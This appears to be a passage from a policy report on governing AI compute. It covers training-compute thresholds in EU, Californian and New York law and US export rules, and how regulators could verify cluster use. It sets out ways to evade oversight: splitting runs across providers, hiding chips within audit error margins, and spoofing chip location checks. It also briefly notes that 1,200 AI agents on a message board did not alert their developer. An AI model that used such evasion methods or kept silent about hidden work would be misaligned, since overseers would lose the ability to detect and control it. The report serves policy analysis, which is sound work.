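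A network that no government can switch off also has advantages, since no government or company can monopolise it. Cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and smaller countries from depending on a few suppliers. Decentralised training could also use private data that owners would not give to a large developer, such as conversations, car sensor readings and security camera footage. The data would stay where it is, and only changes to the model's weights would leave, so several countries could train a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad.

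These benefits don't all require a network without an off-switch. Hospitals could keep their records at home while an accountable organisation coordinated the training and could stop it. The privacy is also limited, since models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. The case for spreading power does depend on having no central authority, which conflicts with being able to shut the network down. Kryś and colleagues take no side, but suggest that governments may not need to intervene if defences against decentralised models improve and those models stay well behind the best ones. Since decentralised training runs are still far smaller than frontier runs, regulators can probably leave such projects alone for now.

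### Whoever commands the system gains unusual power

If developers solve the problem of control, misuse by the owner becomes a more serious problem, because a reliably obedient system puts all its abilities at its owner's disposal. People who want to misuse an army or a large company need many others to carry out their orders, and some may refuse or tell a newspaper. The owner of 180,000 obedient copies of such a system would need far fewer people. Amodei's January essay treats concentrated capability as a central danger. Quartz summarises his argument as the claim that power grows faster than institutions do, and also reads the essay as an attempt to position his own company.

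Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, uses this argument against regulation. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He argues that if the state controlled every large system, the danger would remain under a different owner. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers.

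Rules can favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 percent of its revenue, while one with $100 million pays 20 percent. Lawmakers can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small developers, and Amodei's proposals apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. That doesn't help companies that are trying to reach the frontier, and new competition would have to come from them.

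The danger from government depends on which powers it gets. The power to halt a training run wouldn't let an official make 180,000 copies of an AI work for the government. But the official could threaten to halt a run unless the company did the government a favour, which is a reason to make officials publish their grounds and to let companies appeal to a court. Amodei wants authorities to follow clear procedures before they block a model, and wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's. Neither measure would do much to restrain a government that ran the system itself, so the case for outside oversight applies to governments as well as companies.

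## Which clusters and training runs a rule covers

Before a government can supervise the largest AI systems, it has to define them in terms that companies can measure. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute, which they can measure as the amount used in a training run, the capacity of a cluster, or the amount used to run a finished model. When a developer links several sites, the choice of measure can determine whether a rule applies.

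Suppose a company owns four sites with 30,000 H100s each, connects them by fibre and spends 90 days training one model on all of them. Each chip has a theoretical rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reaches 40 percent of it:

capacity of one site = 30,000 × 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

capacity of all four = 4 × 3 × 10¹⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

training compute = 1.2 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

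This would be a large project but not an extraordinary one. The 120,000 chips are about 8 percent of the H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

### Laws that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer additional duties (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

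California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a model must also be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would therefore not be covered, however much compute was used to train it.

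The California threshold counts compute used for the original run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the law would cover the model, even though neither stage reaches 10²⁶.

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of a covered model, which combined 10²⁶ operations with computing costs above $100 million. The final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that, like California's law, it counts the computing used in later training along with the original run. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York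 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The four-site run is 37 times the EU threshold and 3.7 times each of the two American ones. At 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, it would pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the third day and the American thresholds of 10²⁶ on the 25th. The number of sites makes no difference, because the thresholds apply to all the computation that went into the model.

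The same should hold for a DiLoCo run. Each site's copy would take only about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the American thresholds, but the finished model comes from all four copies. If the company instead trained four unrelated models, one at each site, none would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, though all four would still exceed the EU threshold.

These laws place their duties on the model's developer. In New York, companies that only host, license, deploy or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the owner of the four sites rented them to another company for the 90 days, the tenant, not the owner, would be the frontier developer. New York also classifies frontier developers that had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year as large frontier developers.

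### Laws that count the capacity of a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 100 Gbit/s. A cluster counted only if its machines were all in one data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

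Each of the four sites in the example has less than a third of the capacity that the order made reportable, but together they exceed it by 20 percent. Under the order, the company would have had to report the training run but none of the hardware. If the same 120,000 chips had been at a single site, it would have had to report both. With both reports, the government could have checked whether they were consistent. With only the report on the run, it would have had to trust the company's figure for how much compute the run used.

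WhiteFibre, an AI infrastructure company, connects two data centres 83 km apart and offers them to customers as one logical cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). They would have been two clusters under the order's definition.

A rule could instead treat sites as one cluster if the link between them is fast enough. This would cover tightly coupled runs, which need very fast links. But a high threshold, such as 100 Gbit/s, would miss sites that exchange data rarely, as Google's did over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Counting all the machines that one company owns or one customer rents would avoid this problem, but would also include machines that never work on the same job.

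Operations per second are also an ambiguous measure, because a chip can do more of them with shorter numbers. A site with 60,000 H100s would be below the order's threshold with 16-bit numbers and above it with 8-bit ones. Thresholds for training runs largely avoid this ambiguity, since training a model with a given number of parameters and tokens takes the same number of operations in either format.

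### The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

The newest American rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an export control that counts capacity across several sites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and the department may still change it.

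The rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" semiconductors and models, but it uses the term to mean artificial intelligence, not superintelligence. A footnote explains that an earlier executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the semiconductors in question are ordinary AI accelerators.

The aim is to stop companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, or from Macau, from renting computing power that they are not allowed to buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. For a single chip:

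TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is about 16,000 in both cases. TPP therefore removes most of the ambiguity in operations per second. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 750 H100s, which matches a TechCrunch estimate quoted in UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

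That limit is low compared with the others. At 40 percent of their theoretical rate, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. But the department wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can run many copies.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has *or* in place of *and*. If any one of the three features is enough, two data centres might count as linked because one stores backups for the other. If all three are required, an operator might argue that sites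 sharing only a training run are separate. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address how sites are added up when they comment on the rule.

Suppose the sites in the four-site example are outside the United States. Each has a TPP of 480 million, 40 times the limit. If an American company uses all the chips, this control doesn't apply, because it depends on who receives the computing power. If a Chinese company rents 200 chips at each site, it gets 3.2 million TPP per site and 12.8 million in total. The company stays below the limit at each site but exceeds it if the sites are linked.

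The rule also covers computing power supplied through intermediaries, and customers elsewhere that train models for a company from a restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips a data centre installed years ago, because a later change of customer may require a new authorisation. Data centres that supplied such companies before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

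The department's authority to do this is less certain. It used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both the earlier advice and the department's support for the bill. The rule remains in force unless a court or the department suspends it.

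The table applies all these definitions to the four-site run.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Result for the four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered: 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| California's SB 53 | Compute used to train a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered: 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Compute used to train a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered if the model falls within the law's link to New York |
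| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Compute used to train a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer would have had to report the run |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Capacity in one data centre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Not covered: 3 × 10¹⁹ at each site |
| Commerce Department rule | Capacity supplied to a company from a restricted country | 12 million TPP | Covered only if such a company gets more than about 750 of the 120,000 chips |

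The Commerce Department's rule is the only one in force that adds up the capacity of linked sites, but it does not apply to American developers. A safety law could use its definition as a model but would need a different test of whom it covers.

### Compute used to run a model

Once the 90 days are over, the company can use the four sites to run the model. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of 180,000 copies, 120,000 H100s could run more than 210,000 copies, each with a context of 100,000 tokens. Running these copies would not add to the model's training compute, so the model's status under the European, Californian and New York thresholds is the same whether the company runs one copy or 210,000.

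This is a serious gap if superintelligence might come from many copies working together. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be below the thresholds in California and New York, however many copies were run. If a second company ran the copies, New York's exemption for companies that only deploy or host other people's models would also cover that company, even if it had organised the copies into a much more capable system.

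Lawmakers could set a separate threshold for the compute used to run a model. But like a limit on the number of copies, it would treat a chatbot service and a team of agents alike. At 20 percent of their theoretical rate, the four sites would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days whether they ran a chatbot or agents. A popular chatbot could exceed any limit low enough to catch a dangerous team of agents.

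A limit on capacity applies whether the chips are training or running a model. Regulators can make exceptions for harmless uses, as the Commerce Department did for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to customers. Katten notes that this exception doesn't cover any system that generates new text, images, software or other content. For any such exception, somebody has to find out what the chips are doing.

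### How well compute measures danger

No law needs compute for its own sake. Lawmakers use it because they want to find dangerous models and can't measure danger directly.

Ansari gives three reasons for basing rules on compute: large sites are visible, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and compute can be measured, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Data and algorithms are harder to count or control.

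Compute also has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before starting it, because the developer has to choose the number of parameters and training tokens and reserve the chips. Tests of what the model can do have to wait until the model exists. If a government wanted to examine the four-site company's safeguards before the training run, planned compute would be one of the few measures it could use.

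A developer could also lie about how it used its chips, but it would still have to buy or rent enough of them for a large run. At 40 percent of the theoretical rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million hours on a single H100. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that would cost almost $140 million. A threshold this high spares universities and most start-ups without a separate exemption.

The main objection to a compute threshold is that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, another developer could match the four-site model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 14 months, and with less than 10²⁵ after a little over three years. The new model would be just as capable but would fall below the threshold.

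The largest training runs are growing about tenfold every 20 months, according to a figure Ansari quotes. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including many that are no longer among the best. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and others to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The AI Act allows updates but has no formula for automatic ones.

The two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator who wants to supervise only the most advanced developers should raise it as their runs grow, but catching every model above a certain level of ability means lowering it as algorithms improve, so no single number can do both. The higher threshold is more useful for the first superintelligence, which will probably come from a developer with an unusual amount of compute. For a model that helps people make weapons, the date when ordinary developers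 can train one matters more.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on changing the law's scope as technology advances.

Distillation also makes the measure less reliable. A developer can use far less compute to train a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model may still learn much of what the large one can do. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models into which a developer had distilled a frontier model's abilities at a cost of at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's definition,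 which New York now follows, has no such clause.

The problem is smaller if the same company makes both models, because the large model already brings the company under the law. It is more serious if a second company collects the large model's answers and trains its own model on them. The original clause measured the cost of distillation instead of the number of operations, which was a sensible way to reach such companies. But costs fall, so a fixed dollar threshold would also go out of date.

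A compute threshold that counts only pre-training would miss a growing share of the compute that makes models capable. California and New York also count later training, including reinforcement learning, which weakens this objection. But a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one spent on pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability.

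Inference is harder to account for. A model can solve more problems with the same training compute if it thinks for longer or has better software around it, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator could not have predicted how much the software would add, even from a perfect estimate of the model's training compute.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat compute as a measurement of danger. They matter less if a government uses compute only to decide which models to examine, and then relies on tests. Examining a harmless model above the threshold takes some of its developer's time and money, but a bigger problem is that nobody outside the company might examine a dangerous model below it. A government could reduce that risk by keeping the power to examine smaller models when it has a specific reason, as the European Commission can.

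### Splitting work to stay under a threshold

Compute structuring means splitting computing work into smaller pieces, for example among several cloud providers, so that each piece stays below a threshold. The term resembles "structuring" in banking, which means breaking up cash transactions so that banks don't report them.

Splitting a training run doesn't change a developer's duties under the California or New York laws, because both laws count the run's total compute. But it can hide that total from everyone except the developer. If the four-site company rented each site from a different provider, each provider would see about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and might reasonably conclude that the run was below 10²⁶. Kryś and colleagues point out that this is difficult to detect unless providers share information. They are unsure how often anyone will attempt it, but low-communication training has made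 it more feasible.

One remedy is to add up each customer's use across all providers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track chip-hours and issue warnings when a customer reaches certain fractions of the threshold. They could do this without looking at the customer's data or code, since they already record chip-hours for billing. For a threshold of 69 million H100-hours, a warning at one tenth would come after about 7 million. The customer would reach that level at each of the four providers well before the end of the run, and comparing the warnings would reveal its total use. Providers may not want to show their customer lists to competitors, so a regulator could collect and add up the figures.

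The sum is useful only if the regulator knows which accounts have the same owner. Four subsidiaries of one company look like four separate customers until someone checks who owns them. Banks already make such checks, and Executive Order 14110 required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

The Commerce Department's rule applies the same idea to chip exports. Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers' direct and indirect owners, and keep records of what they learn. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the government presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. These checks look for owners from restricted countries, but a safety regulator could use similar records to find out that four customers were really one. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on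 customer checks was progressing too slowly to deal with structuring.

Checks on cloud customers do not cover developers that own their machines. To cover these developers, governments would need to register their clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that limits on cluster size alone may miss dispersed training, and recommends thresholds for memory as well as computing rate.

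Memory is a useful second measure because two clusters with the same computing rate can differ greatly in how large a model they can hold, and a limit in FLOP/s or TPP treats them alike. Each of the four sites in the example would have 2.4 million gigabytes, far above any plausible memory threshold. Deciding how low to set either limit is difficult because a lower limit requires more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses to register computers that will never train a large model.

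## How regulators could check what clusters are doing

A compute threshold is of little use if all the figures come from the developer. In April 2026, Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on self-reported figures from developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Verification has to establish where the chips are, what they are running, and whether any chips or jobs are undeclared.

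Answering one of these questions helps little without answers to the others. A regulator may know that all 120,000 of the four-site company's chips are in place and still not know whether they are training a model or serving customers. Records of every job at the four sites won't show what the company is running at a fifth site the regulator doesn't know about.

### Where the chips are

Regulators could start with sales records, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips. But a sales record lists only the first buyer, who may pass the chips on. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, some through university purchases and some through South-East Asia.

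A chip registry would give every chip an identifier and record its movements from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari thinks engineers could build one without new research. However, owners would have to report each move, and a smuggler would not. Regulators therefore need a way to ask the chip itself, and the most promising one measures how long a signal takes:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
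2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the exchange took.

Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets an answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. It could answer late and seem further away than it is, but it could never seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a decoy in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

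Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond to signal checks, so regulators can't at first tell a stolen chip from a stored one. CSET found signal checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommends supplementing them with a small number of inspections.

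This method is rather coarse for a rule about clusters. A one-millisecond error corresponds to 150 km, far more than the distance between the buildings of one data centre. The check can show that chips are in Malaysia, but usually not whether they are in one data centre or two.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring checks of this kind for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. The department would then have 180 days to put the main requirements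 in place, according to the website Legis1.

People disagree about whether the checks would work. In March, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

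On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Colossus 2 alone has over half a million processors. The announcement shows that tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but not how well it works when a customer tries to fool the software.

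The strength of the checks would also depend on the method. Infobae reports that the bill accepts inspections and sworn statements as well as signals from the chip, and a sworn statement again relies on the owner's word. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely.

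The bill was written to stop smuggling and applies to exported chips. A regulator of superintelligence could use only part of it, because the Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Fairwater data centres are all in the United States.

### What the chips are running

An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. The simplest tool is the operator's own log, such as a cloud company's billing records. Cloud companies can also guess the type of job from its use of power, memory and the network. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy.

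Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 large jobs were AI training, and the software correctly classified 95 percent of both the training jobs and the others, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

A stricter method makes the operator commit to a record before it knows which part inspectors will examine. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a version for countries that distrust each other:

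1. Devices called network taps observe the data that passes between servers. The inspectors receive a short digital fingerprint of it, and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the records at random.
3. The operator puts those records into a secure computer, which compares them with the fingerprints and runs the declared calculation again.
4. The computer reports the result in a format agreed in advance and reveals nothing else.

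The operator can't replace a record afterwards, because the new one would not match its fingerprint. Random checks are also efficient:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^checks

If 1 percent of the records are false, 100 checks have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95 percent chance.

During a training run, the operator would save the model's weights at intervals and record which texts the model was trained on in between. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether they get the next saved weights. But rounding makes the same calculation give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator can try to hide something within them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists code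 and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem.

Rerunning samples of the declared work shows that it happened, but the same chips could also have done something else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rule that lets a cluster run models but not train them. Its author would trust the checks to slow training substantially only if they did at least one of three things: account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or leave less than 0.01 percent of the output capacity for hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that came close enough.

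The chips could supply some of the evidence. An H100 can reject software that lacks a valid signature, isolate a job, and issue a signed statement about the code it ran. Companies already use these features to protect data in the cloud. But Ansari reports that the existing versions did not yet support jobs across many accelerators, so they could not cover a large training run.

An operation counter built into each chip would be more useful for enforcing a FLOP threshold. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, with about 40,000 transistors each. Their combined transistor count would equal half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might be able to falsify their readings.

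The security such a counter needs depends on the opponent. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly attack the software. A government can open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits, but it is unlikely to manage this for thousands of chips, so it would do better to tamper with the design before manufacture. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows traces of tampering, since hardware that nobody can tamper with is probably unachievable.

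### Accounting for all of a company's compute

Regulators could also ask a company for a full account of how it uses its chips, as a tax office asks for a full account of income, and have auditors check it for mistakes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, designed a four-step version of this to show whether a company has moved its chips from making models more capable to other work.

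First, the company logs every job and the chip-hours it used. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code, the data, and any agents or further jobs that the job started. When the company runs a model for customers, it records the number of tokens and whether the output is later used for training. It also records the conversation unless the customer's contract forbids storing it.

In the second step, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit this boundary is hard to define. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

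Third, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a sample of its other research projects, for example 30, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute under that heading went into capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

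Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in their financial reports.

In Dean and Larsen's example, an ordinary company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities, including 2 percent that serves customers but also produces training data. A company that had slowed down would use 20 percent for capabilities. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error in the account to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is the size of the possible error, not the chance that cheating goes undetected, and they derive it by argument rather than from a trial.

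If the 6 percent applies to all the compute of a company with a million H100-equivalents, the error could hide a large training run:

hidden chips = 0.06 × 1,000,000 = 60,000

hidden compute = 60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 19 times the EU threshold and nearly twice California's. The account would be accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but it could not prove that a company had complied with a ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The problem grows with the industry, because 6 percent of ten million chips is 600,000. To enforce such a ban, a regulator needs evidence about individual jobs as well as the totals.

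### Finding what nobody has declared

Undeclared work can take place at a known site or a hidden one. At a known site, inspectors can look for it by comparing the electricity the chips used with what the declared jobs should have needed. Power meters are cheap and most large sites have them, but the comparison is reliable only if the estimate of what each job needs is accurate. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training.

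Satellite images can help to find hidden sites by showing construction, cooling equipment and, in infrared, waste heat. Epoch AI tracks very large campuses this way but finds smaller sites harder to spot. The hidden run in the example could fit into one of those smaller sites, because 60,000 H100-equivalents need only about 51 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing speed.

Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a registry. Ansari rates inspections as possible today, since they need no new technology. But they take a lot of work, and nobody is watching between visits. They also don't reveal hidden sites unless inspectors may visit places the owner never declared.

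People who work on a secret project may be the best source of information about it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do, along with audits, software and hardware. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would also forbid employers from punishing these informants and require the government to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval.

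Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person on a project independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 64 percent with 50 people and 98 percent with 200. This protection will weaken if AI agents take over most of the work. In July, none of the 1,200 agents on the message board alerted OpenAI. On the same assumption, a company that needed only ten people for a secret run would have an 18 percent chance of exposure.

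### Combining the tools

None of these tools is reliable enough to use alone. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could detect violations by itself if fully developed:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

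If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, only one violation in eight would get past all three. But the failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that controls a site can intimidate the staff and tamper with the sensors at the same time.

The layers also differ in readiness. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A determined cheat could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve many problems. Inspectors could add some types of taps and sensors to existing chips, whereas new security features may require new chips.

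Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" means that only engineering remains, "requires R&D" means that nobody has a working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature. The table shows some of the measures and how they are affected if an owner spreads a job over several sites.

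| Measure | Rating | Effect of several sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Currently deployable | Someone has to combine the records of all providers |
| Recognising the type of job | Currently deployable if operators cooperate | Less accurate when a run uses several providers |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough checks | Each site is smaller and stands out less |
| Inspections | Currently deployable | More places to visit, perhaps in several countries |
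| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term, in software | Little, since each chip answers for itself |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Little, since it follows chips and not buildings |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Requires R&D | Inspectors need saved weights and data from every site |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Little, if a regulator can add up the counts |
| Training only with several parties' digital approval | Speculative | Every site would have to enforce it |

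Measures that track individual chips work best for linked sites, but the one that would count operations does not exist yet. Monitoring the network between sites loses most of its value, because DiLoCo's rare exchanges are much easier to disguise than the traffic of a tightly coupled run, which would be hard to explain as ordinary. Regulators would therefore have to place taps inside each site, where the chips still exchange data constantly.

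An inspector could expose a hidden partner site by repeating part of the training run. Each DiLoCo round ends by averaging the results from all sites, so an inspector who repeats the calculation with data from only one site would get different weights and could ask what caused the difference. This works only if the repeated part includes the end of a round and the operator has declared the run.

There may be too little time to develop and deploy the more ambitious hardware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop security features on chips and another four years before enough chips have them. If companies started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can demand such features only while a few countries control the making of advanced chips. This control has weakened by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case and lasts until about 2036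 in the optimistic case.

### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Many verification proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, visit sites, install cameras and take samples from the surroundings. Like nuclear material, chips have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted, and come from a small number of suppliers. A chip registry would be the counterpart of the IAEA's accounts.

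But chips don't emit radiation that a detector at a border could pick up. A finished model is also a file that can be copied, unlike enriched uranium, so finding the chips after a secret training run has ended does not undo it. Inspectors therefore have to discover a violation within the weeks or months that training takes, or at least before the owner can run many copies. The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build, and the IAEA can only inspect countries that agree to it.

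Arms control may be more useful as a source of experience than as a blueprint. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States discussed inspections. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

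The 6 percent margin in Dean and Larsen's scheme raises the same kind of choice. A government can't calculate whether the risk of a hidden run of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is acceptable, because that depends on what it thinks such a run could produce and on what it would have to reveal about its own data centres to get a smaller margin.

Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. For example, better AI analysis of the records reveals more violations but also more secrets. The inspected country then has a reason to hand over less. This leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

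He also warns against taking the comparison too far. Some nuclear agreements depended on the fact that each side could destroy the other and neither could change this. If the first country with a superintelligence gained a lasting advantage, the leader in the race would have little reason to accept inspections. Verification can help countries that don't trust each other, but only if they already want restraint.

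### Privacy and trade secrets

Daley's dilemma applies to companies too, and some checks expose much more confidential information than others. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is. The job logs in Dean and Larsen's scheme would show an auditor which experiments a company runs and on which data, and often what its customers typed. A network tap can intercept the model's weights, which may be worth more than the data centre building.

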